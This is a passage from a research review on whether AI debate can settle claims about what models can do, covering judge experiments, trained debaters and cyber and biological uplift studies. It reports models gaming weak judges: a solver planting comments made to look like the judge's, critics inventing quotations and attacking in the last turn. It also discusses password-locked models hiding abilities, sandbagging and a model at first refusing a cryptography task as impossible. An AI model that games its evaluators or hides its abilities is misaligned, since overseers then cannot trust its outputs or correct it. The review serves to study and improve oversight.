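Judges who were confident after a debate were right more often. Across the debate and discussion conditions, judges were right 61% of the time after reading the debate. Those who reported confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. A developer could accept only confident verdicts and treat the rest as draws, but nearly three-quarters of cases in this experiment would then have been draws, and most decisions would have depended on the developer's rule for handling them.

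### Verdicts that follow style

Irving and colleagues hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one, which assumes that judges respond to the content of an argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how far judges also respond to its style. In their experiment, also from October 2026, 369 people each read one debate about a detective story they had not seen. One language model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches in one of four styles, each meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment.

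The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers applied it equally often to true and false accusations, so style swayed the judges whether or not the accusation was right. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone because too few people had read each version.

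An effect of this size can reverse the incentive that debate relies on. If an honest debater would normally win 55% of debates, an opponent who gained 8.6 points from style would reduce that to about 46%, and training would then favour the dishonest side. Liu and colleagues did not train any debaters, so they don't know whether models would learn these styles without instruction. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect they measured is probably larger than an arbitrary change of style would produce. Only one side in each debate used a special style, and the effects might partly cancel out if both did.

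Recognising the technique seemed to help. The 30% of participants who correctly identified which side had used it picked that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Neither comparison was randomised, so more careful readers may have been more likely to recognise the technique or concentrate on physical evidence, and also more likely to judge correctly.

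Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. However, they used only four mystery stories, and the honest side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier.

This is a particular worry for ability claims because a laboratory plan or a safety case is normally long and technical. A judge who can't follow the details has to rely mostly on how competent the document sounds.

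### How a question about a model's abilities differs

The judges in these experiments chose between two fixed answers, and the researchers knew which was right. In most cases the debaters could also use a text that contained the answer or good evidence for it. A dispute about what a model can do can also be posed as a choice between two answers, but it lacks much of the information that made the experiments work.

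Once the task, budget and success rate are fixed, the debaters have two definite answers to argue for, "can" and "cannot". In the experiments, though, each debater usually argued for a specific account, such as that the gardener did it or that the spaceship wanted its passengers unharmed. Alice, who argues "can", has a specific account if she can name a method. Bob can only claim that every method fails, and nobody has tested whether judges find that harder to believe.

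The researchers needed to know the correct answers to score the judges. A developer testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't know the correct answer, so if the judge wrongly decides that the model can't do something, the developer may not find out until someone uses the model to do it.

The most serious difference is probably that there is no complete source to quote. Bob can quote test records as accurately as the debaters quoted the science fiction stories, but the records cover only the attempts somebody has made.

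The experiments also counted misses and false alarms equally, and their best accuracy would still be too low for a severe danger. Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability, and reaches the right verdict after a debate 88% of the time, whether or not the model has it. After a verdict of "cannot", there is still a 3.3% chance that the model has the ability, which is above the 2% threshold for a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm. At 57.6% accuracy, the chance is 15.5%.

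None of these researchers asked judges what an AI model can do, and as of December 2026 nobody else appears to have done so in a published debate experiment with human judges. The closest is the October experiment on inventions, where the general beliefs included "humans have developed supersonic aircraft" and "humans have not been able to". These resemble claims about what a model can or cannot do, but a single Concorde flight is enough to show which one is true. The positive belief was true in all ten topics, so someone who always assumed that people had succeeded would have got every general question right. The results therefore can't show whether people recognise when a claim that something cannot be done is true.

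### The missing experiment

To run the missing experiment, researchers would need models whose abilities they knew and the judges didn't. They could start with a harmless skill, such as translating a language they had just invented. No existing model could have seen the language, so the researchers would control which models learned it. The models would have to work without dictionaries and grammar books, since Gemini translated Kalamang when given both.

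Four kinds of model would cover the main mistakes a judge could make. One is a password-locked model, which researchers train to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password.

| Model | What ordinary tests show | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the language | Correct translations | Can |
| Learned it, but is password-locked | Failures | Can |
| Never learned it | Failures | Cannot |
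| Never learned it, but writes fluent, wrong translations | Translations that look plausible | Cannot |

The second and third models matter most, and their test records should look the same, so that a judge who read only the records would have to guess which model was which. If judges did better than chance after a debate, the debate must have added something that was not in the records.

The researchers should also vary what Alice knows. In one version, she would know the password and could demonstrate the skill at once. In another, she would know that the model had the skill but not how to unlock it, while Bob divided all the permitted prompts into groups and denied that any prompt worked. This would be the first direct test of an obfuscated argument about a model's abilities with human judges. In a third version, Alice would know only what was in the test records, as two weaker models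 would in an outside debate. Some judges should have an answer key for checking translations, but others should work without one, because nobody has an answer key for an untested laboratory plan.

An experiment on debate would need several comparison groups of judges. One group would see only the test records. A second would also see the debaters' evidence but not their arguments, and Parrish and colleagues' results make this group essential. A third would hear a single consultant argue for an assigned answer, and a fourth would hear a single consultant argue for the answer it believed.

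Judges would give a probability before and after each debate, so that the researchers could separate the debate's effect from the judges' earlier opinions of AI. Each debater should speak first in half of the debates about every model, to avoid the problem with Liu and colleagues' four stories. The researchers should also choose the voting panels in advance and report misses and false alarms separately, because a method that made judges say "can" more often would catch more locked models but also wrongly flag more harmless ones.

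The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose judges who saw only the records missed 40% of the locked models, and debate reduced this to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 150 judges in each of the two groups. They would need about another 300 for the models that never learned the language, for a total of about 600 people just to compare debate with the records. They should also use dozens of models and debates, because judges who read the same debate tend to make the same mistakes.

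If judges did better with debate than with the test records only when Alice knew the password, and did just as well when they saw her demonstration without any arguments, then the arguments added nothing. A developer should then spend its money on finding demonstrations. If judges also did better with debate when Alice knew that the ability existed but could not unlock it, that would be the first evidence from human judges that debate can reveal an ability without a demonstration. It would not show how well judges would do with a model that had learned to hide an ability on its own, because researchers can make a copy of a locked model reveal its ability whenever they like, but they would have no password for a model that had taught itself to hide one.

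## Experiments with model judges and trained debaters

Many researchers use a weaker model in place of the human judge, because an experiment with 600 people is slow and expensive, while an AI model can judge thousands of debates in a day. Model judges also make it practical to train debaters, which takes far more verdicts than people could give.

### When the judge can see everything

Human judges gained most from debate when the debaters could quote a story that the judges couldn't read. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Across nine sets of questions, including some on mathematics and logic, model judges did better after debates than after consultancies in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

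A harder test is whether judges answer more accurately after a debate than on their own. They usually did when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate slightly improved GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0's. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and of Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself.

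Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how quickly oversight fails as the gap in strength grows. They treated it as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and gave each player an Elo rating, the system used in chess:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400</sup>)

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in a game wins 9% of the time. A model's rating in a game may rise faster or slower than its general ability. The researchers measured general ability using ratings from a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They calculated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability if trusted models could oversee slightly stronger ones in a series of steps. The success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting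 malicious code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. All four rates were lower against stronger opponents.

Debate's lead may be smaller than it looks. Engels and colleagues modelled their debates on those of Kenton and colleagues, whose judges chose between two answers and so could be right 50% of the time by guessing. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better on most of the question sets, and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. However, Engels and colleagues assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other.

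### Two conditions for a useful critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, helps explain why results vary so much. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

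The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for favouring one verdict. For each verdict, F1 combines precision (how often the judge is right when giving that verdict) with recall (how many of the cases that deserve it receive it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves every solution has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378. In the table, a gain of 0.01 counts as one point. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem for itself.

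| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82%, 31% |
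| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67%, 53% |

The three pairs that gained met two conditions. First, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone wasn't enough to produce a gain. In the two pairs that didn't gain, the judge could classify solutions about as well as the critic, so the critic had little to add.

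Second, the judge checked the critic's objections. The two judges that gained nothing tended to summarise what each side had said, and they checked less when a critic was present than when there was none.

Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, debate cut judges' approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed their rejection rate for right ones. A one-sided explanation makes a judge more likely to approve a solution, whether or not it is right, but a critic can point to something specific, such as an input that makes the program fail.

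Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. A developer could therefore use one independent critique instead of a long exchange, at least for tasks like these.

The researchers warn that five pairs are too few to establish a law, though they can support a hypothesis. Even if the critic's advantage and the gain were unrelated, there would be a one in ten chance that the three pairs with the largest advantage were the three that gained. The successful pairs were also the most capable overall, and the other two met neither condition, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more.

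In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by the same researchers (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), added three pairs on mathematics, two of which gained from debate. In one of these, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after debates and 0.682 after consultancies, but it scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so debate had only avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence.

Elasky and colleagues also found that judges tended to repeat critics' mistakes. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder questions, which would explain some of the drop, but they suspect that their judges were often "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. If so, the gain came from the judge copying a critic that was a better classifier, and it would disappear if the critic misled the judge on purpose.

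A commenter objected that this isn't really debate, since the critic may agree with the proposer and neither has an incentive to win. That objection is valid, and it limits what these results can show about the honest-debater premise, which concerns beating an opponent who is trying to win. The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 exaggerated the gain. On plain accuracy, the three original pairs gained 7.6 to 10.9 points, and the gains were still statistically clear.

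### Judges from different model families

In an October 2026 experiment using debaters with assigned sides, the results depended heavily on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested model judges on the same invention debates that had helped its human judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by a similar amount. None of three small open models improved, and one, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

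Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy. The researchers therefore also instructed judges to hold a false general belief about the topic, which made nearly all of their first answers wrong. After a debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A model judge that starts with a strong belief that no AI system can do laboratory work may be just as hard to correct.

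Taking a vote among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 brought no significant gain over a single copy. When three copies discussed a debate, those in the minority gave in more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%). Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. A developer who wants a panel of model judges should therefore choose models that are likely to make different mistakes.

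### A weaker critic and a stronger model

Suppose two weaker models, Bob and Alice, debate whether a stronger model can break into a well-defended server. Bob presents a safety case arguing that it cannot, and Alice critiques it. The first condition requires Alice to be better than the judge at telling true inability claims from false ones. She may be, if she knows more attack methods than the judge or has time to run more tests. But if the judge is an experienced security specialist and Alice has never seen the kind of attack the stronger model would use, she may have no advantage. Adding her could then do harm if the judge relies on her instead of checking the claim.

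Her agreement with Bob would be weak evidence even if she had some skill. Suppose she objects to 60% of false inability claims and 10% of true ones, and the judge initially thinks the model is 20% likely to have the ability. If she raises no objection, that probability falls only to 10%. For it to fall to 2%, she would have to object to about 93% of false claims. The critics in the May experiment erred mostly by approving wrong solutions, and the same error in this debate would mean missing a dangerous ability.

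Judges who heard only the proposer were too ready to agree. The finding about wrong answers suggests having the proposer argue that the stronger model cannot do a dangerous task and having the critic attack that claim. Debate would then help most with the more serious mistake, which is concluding that the model lacks an ability it has.

Before relying on Alice, a developer can measure her advantage over the judge by giving both the same claims about older models whose abilities it already knows and comparing their scores. If Alice is right 80% of the time and the judge 70%, and their mistakes are independent, about 300 claims would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Alice might still have no advantage on a new model that works differently from the older ones.

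Objections are also harder to check in this setting. In a debate about a program, the judge can work through the input that supposedly breaks it. But if Alice objects that Bob overlooked a way to split the attack among several copies of the model, the judge needs someone to try it. A judge who can't run the test can only decide whether Alice sounds convincing, which is how the unsuccessful judges behaved.

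### Training a solver against a critic

In the experiments above, researchers told models to debate but didn't train them to win. Training might produce better debaters or more skilful liars. In an early attempt, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training the debaters made the judge more accurate on questions about stories it couldn't read.

Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a harder case in August 2026, using mathematics problems with nothing hidden. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both solver and critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the solver's answer was right. The judge never saw the true answers and did not learn during training. It gave eight verdicts on each debate. If six favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

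Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments made to look as if the judge had written them. The judge's own written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy declined from an early peak.

With a critic, the judge remained about as good at recognising correct answers throughout training, and the solver kept its peak accuracy. That peak was also slightly higher:

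| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Accuracy was 72.6% with training on the judge's verdicts, 74.7% with the critic, and 77.3% with training on true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two points is small, but the stability matters more, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

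The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode this simple instruction, and the solver reached a similar peak accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to train a model out of sandbagging, but the researchers didn't test a model that had learned to underperform for reasons of its own.

### Critics that learn to fool the judge

These results depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a separate account of the work. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. The drawback of the word limit is that a subtle flaw may take more than 150 words to explain.

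Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for flaws it called catastrophic. Some of its objections were sound, such as those about skipped steps, but others quibbled about the wording of the problem. The researchers had told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely confirmed them, because objecting earned it more reward. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable, although extra rounds had not helped in the May experiment.

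Another team trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on easier mathematics problems, also with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that this model could already solve most of the problems and recognise correct solutions, so it had little to gain from honest criticism, whereas their own solver and critic both had room to improve.

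The solver could improve while the judge got worse because a solver can learn from a biased judge as long as better solutions are still rewarded somewhat more than worse ones. If the judge approves 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, training still favors correct solutions, even though the judge rejects most of them. Developers who train this way can discard the critic afterwards and keep the solver. In a debate about a model's abilities, the developer needs the verdict itself, so a judge that rejects most true claims is not good enough. Success in training a solver is therefore only indirect evidence that debate can determine what a model can do.

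Training a critic to win also removes the signal that helped the judges in the May experiment. The critic in that experiment was free to agree, so its opinion was informative. After training, a critic objects to true and false claims alike, and the judge has to decide based on the quality of each objection.

Another result bears directly on the honest-debater premise. Brown-Cohen and Kenton rewarded a critic for judging solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they then rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too erratic to learn from.

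It is unclear how much the critic itself needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training with less compute by generating up to 50 solutions per question and 50 critiques of each, then selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge liked most lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference. In contrast, Brown-Cohen and Kenton found in preliminary runs that a critic gave no benefit unless it learned alongside the solver. Arcadia tested its selection method on only 28 questions, and the method can't reveal tricks that a critic would learn by practising on many questions.

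A judge can also be exploited when it is stronger than the model in training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics against various judges, with no critic. One judge was three times the size of the model. Its approval rate rose from 68% to nearly 100%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With a much better judge, accuracy stayed at 33%. The judges that were worst at recognising correct answers before training were fooled most afterwards. The gap in ability between judge and model predicted this less well, but Wang had only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations. If the judge's own skill does matter more, a developer should use the strongest judge it can trust, even when the debaters are far more capable.

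### Without an answer key

All these researchers could tell when a judge had been misled because they knew the right answers. A developer who sees only the judge's verdicts can notice a critic that wins every debate, but a critic that wins slightly too often may look like one that is finding real flaws. Rising reward is not clear evidence of honest debate either, since reward rose when the solver was fooling the judge. In mathematics a judge can at least check a calculation, so plausible falsehoods may be harder to expose in other subjects.

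For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest keeping a stronger judge out of training and using its verdicts as a substitute for the truth. Researchers could test the method this way with small models, but not with the most capable model available.

A developer could also mix in debates on questions whose answers it knows. If the judge's accuracy fell from 85% to 70% during training, 100 such debates would be enough to detect the drop more than 95% of the time, with less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. This check would be reliable only if the debaters treated these questions like the others.

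An answer key for ability claims is likely to mislabel some real abilities as "cannot", because that label often means only that nobody has succeeded yet. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 claims about older models and labels 300 of them "can" and 700 "cannot". If 5% of the "cannot" labels are wrong, the key misses 35 real abilities. Training on this key would penalise Alice for persuading the judge that any of the 35 exist, unless she could also produce a success that made the developer correct the label. She would learn to raise only the dangers she could demonstrate and to leave out those she had good reason to suspect.

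## Cyber and biological claims: what a judge can check

How much Alice can demonstrate depends on the kind of danger. A judge can often have someone test a claimed cyberattack on a copy of the target, but nobody can let a novice try to make a biological weapon. For a biological claim, the judge has to rely on experts' opinions of a written plan, or on safer tests that may not reflect a real attempt.

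### A debate about cyberattacks

Suppose Bob argues that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk, using the *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Its worked example concerns a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. Bob has to show that the model would not make this person as effective at attacking critical national infrastructure as someone with one to three years of professional security experience.

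Bob can't let the analyst attack a power station, so he uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string of text as proof. He sets a pass mark and reports that the model fell short. Alice takes most of her objections from the template's own list of ways such an argument can fail.

| Bob's step | Alice's objection | What could settle it |
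|---|---|---|
| The developer will notice new kinds of attack after release | Harm may come before anyone reacts, and nobody can recall published weights | Only a forecast |
| Bob has covered the easiest routes to harm | Governments keep some attack methods secret | The model succeeds by a route he missed |
| The exercises resemble real targets | The developer has a commercial reason to pick exercises the model fails | The model breaks into a realistic copy of a real network |
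| The pass mark matches an experienced attacker | Volunteers in a study may be less determined than criminals | A trial with people, and opinion about how realistic it was |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Attackers may have better tools or private training data | The model passes with a better setup |
| The model did not underperform on purpose | Fine-tuning on poor examples can leave an ability hidden | A retrained copy passes |

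A successful run could win the debate for Alice in four of the six rows. She should probably start with elicitation, because she only has to supply a better setup and have the testers repeat exercises they already have. The judge needs no security expertise to read the result, since the model either produces the hidden text or doesn't. Bob can set a cautious pass mark, as the template suggests, to give himself a margin of safety.

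The judge also has to be sure the test network is sealed off from the internet. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic settled one claim about a model's abilities by producing a result that other people could check. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's model Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and gave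 it only occasional guidance.

The attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million, from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>. Anthropic published code that runs the attack, so a judge who didn't understand the mathematics could test it by creating a new key, keeping the secret part hidden and seeing whether the program recovered it.

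HAWK's designers had the knowledge and the motive to find a flaw in the attack. Their team included researchers at a Dutch university and a Dutch research centre, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Anthropic sent them the attack in June. They confirmed it and withdrew HAWK from the competition on July 29, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Their confirmation matters because a judge can watch the attack work only on the smallest version of HAWK. The larger versions are still too strong to break in practice, so the claim that they are also weaker than advertised rests on a mathematical argument.

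The model's second result depends entirely on such an argument. It is an attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it requires the victim to encrypt about 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choosing, far more than any computer could. The model found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Judging some claims in computer security therefore also depends on expert opinion.

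The AES work also shows that an early failure can be misleading. At first the model would not work on the problem and insisted that nobody could improve on existing attacks. Bob could have quoted those runs as evidence that the model couldn't do it. A researcher then told the model that it needed more prompting because models tend to assume such problems are impossible. The model rewrote its own instructions to search for new ideas, and after a few more messages urging it to aim higher, it found the attack.

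### A debate about a biological weapon

Now suppose Alice claims that a model would greatly increase a novice's chance of making a known biological weapon. She presents a plan that a novice wrote with the model's help, and Bob says one stage would fail. The judge can ask experts to rate that stage, but they may disagree. A written test of the relevant knowledge would be quicker to mark, but Bob can reply that answering questions is different from doing laboratory work. The judge could also order a trial with harmless materials, but it would take months, and the debaters would still argue about how closely it resembled the real task.

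Alice claims that the model provides uplift, but one novice's success with it proves little without a control group. In the largest laboratory trial so far, five of the 76 people who had only the internet completed the main tasks. Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK needed no control group because experts had studied HAWK for two years without finding the attack.

Four studies published in 2026 tried to measure uplift directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) had novices do laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) gave novices problems to solve on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues) asked novices to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.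 The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial of biological plans before the release of the Beam model.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Who or what decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, over eight weeks | Internet only | Laboratory measurements | 5.2% finished the main tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | Mostly answer keys | About four times as accurate with models |
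| Gupta and colleagues | 527 novices | Internet search | 67 experts | Clear uplift for radiological plans only |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small group of novices | A rival model, Kimi K3 | 14 pass-or-fail criteria | Not statistically significant |

The computer tasks and the laboratory work gave very different results. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical experiments. The critique *Novice Uplift?* points out that the fourfold gain is also less dramatic than it sounds, since accuracy was only about 5% without models and 17% with them.

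Bob could cite the laboratory trial, but it is weak evidence for "cannot". So few people finished the main tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.7 to 2.6). Participants with models also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't rule out greater uplift from current ones.

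Repeating the trial for every new model would be impractical. It took eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, and the results appeared almost six months after it ended. By then, developers had released newer models.

### Experts who disagree or fall behind

When a judge asks experts instead, the verdict can depend on which experts answer. Gupta and colleagues asked two panels, one of scientists and one of experts on how terrorists and security forces operate, to estimate the chance that each plan as a whole would cause mass casualties. Neither panel knew whether a model had helped write the plan. For biological plans written with the model, the scientists' average estimate was 2.6% and the other panel's was 19.6%.

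The study's threshold for concern was 4%, based on the record of past plots, and the researchers compared it with the lower of the two averages. The model therefore passed, but it would have failed if they had used the higher average or the midpoint, which is about 11%. A plan has to overcome both scientific and practical obstacles, so if each panel sees only one kind, the lower average is closer to the truth. But if the scientists underestimated how easily a model could help someone correct a mistake, using the lower average would hide a real danger. The choice didn't affect the study's overall conclusion, because the model also showed no material uplift in biology. Nobody can find out which panel was right, because nobody will carry out the plans.

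Experts can also be wrong when they predict results that are later measured. For the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish the main tasks. Both figures were too high, and the predicted advantage for the model group did not appear. A judge who had trusted those forecasts would have favoured Alice.

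Many people took the completed trial's results as evidence that novices fail because they lack hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by going back to the participants' conversations and notebooks. They found that 27 people in the model group had failed at one planning step that they could do entirely on a computer, whereas the original analysis had counted only four. Another four had chosen the wrong method. So only 29 people, rather than 56, had reached the bench with a plan that could work. Twelve of them succeeded, which raises the success rate at the bench from 21% to as much as 41%.

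The models had often given these participants wrong advice, but the 2026 models the researchers tested no longer made several of those mistakes. This weakens Bob's argument that a lack of hands-on skill will keep novices from harming themselves or others. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, likewise warn biosecurity professionals against relying on this argument.

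The experts may also know less than the model they are grading. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI help, so the comparison favors the novices. But models working alone often did better still, which suggests the novices were not getting the most out of them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that even experts can no longer reliably evaluate what these models do. If an expert rejects a step in Alice's plan, the judge can't easily tell whether the step is wrong or just new to the expert.

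### Critics who know too much

To show that a plan would fail, Bob has to understand the subject well enough to find the flaw, which often means knowing what would have worked. An honest Alice has the same problem when she attacks a false inability claim, because the route Bob missed may be a working route to a weapon. A developer can't avoid this problem by using a critic with no dangerous knowledge, since that critic would have little to contribute.

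Ordinary safeguards would also hinder the critic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. It adds that harmful and beneficial uses are often hard to tell apart. A filter strict enough to stop the malicious user would probably stop an honest debater too, so the developer would have to run the debate with a version of the model that answers dangerous questions, and guard that version closely.

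The debate can also improve the plan. Suppose a plan has five stages, each with an independent 50% chance of working, so the whole plan works about 3% of the time. Bob wins the debate by explaining what is wrong with four of the stages. If a reader could use his explanations to raise those four stages to 90%, the repaired plan would work about 33% of the time. The judge would have reached the right verdict about the original plan, but the transcript would show readers how to make it about ten times as likely to succeed.

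Gupta and colleagues avoided some of this danger by telling their graders not to supply missing details or explain which steps were wrong. The graders only gave scores. That is sensible for a study, but a debate needs the critic to name a specific flaw that the judge can examine. Prover-estimator debate might be a partial compromise, because the estimator only gives probabilities. But a reader could still learn from these which steps to work on, and a person still has to judge one small claim at the end.

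Cyber debates produce dangerous transcripts too, but defenders can often fix the weakness before anyone publishes the details. Anthropic shared its attack with HAWK's designers about a month before releasing it, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. A flaw in widely used cryptography takes much longer to fix, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of the weaknesses they announced in December. Biology has no general equivalent of a software update, so a transcript describing a workable weapon could stay dangerous for decades.

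### Cleared judges, restricted transcripts and stand-in tasks

One remedy is to let only people with security clearance judge the debate, since they could hear about secret attack methods. The cyber template already recommends working with national security authorities for this reason. But there may be very few suitable people. MCNAIR, in a September 2026 review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic's tests for help with novel weapons may have involved fewer than ten experts. A small group with similar training is likely to share blind spots, and clearance does not help its members follow a plan that is beyond their ability.

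A developer could also restrict the transcript and publish only the verdict, the types of claim in dispute and the debaters' probabilities. Outsiders would have to trust the verdict without being able to check it. Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the count from four failures to 27 only because they had the participants' conversations and notebooks. A second cleared team should therefore read the full transcript independently and publish how often it disagreed with the first.

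Removing the dangerous details from a transcript may not be enough if an AI system can work them out again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group SecureBio have built a related test of whether AI agents can recreate specialised biological software from limited public information (AISI, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). A developer could test a censored transcript in a similar way, by asking a capable model to fill in the gaps and having a cleared expert compare its answers with the original.

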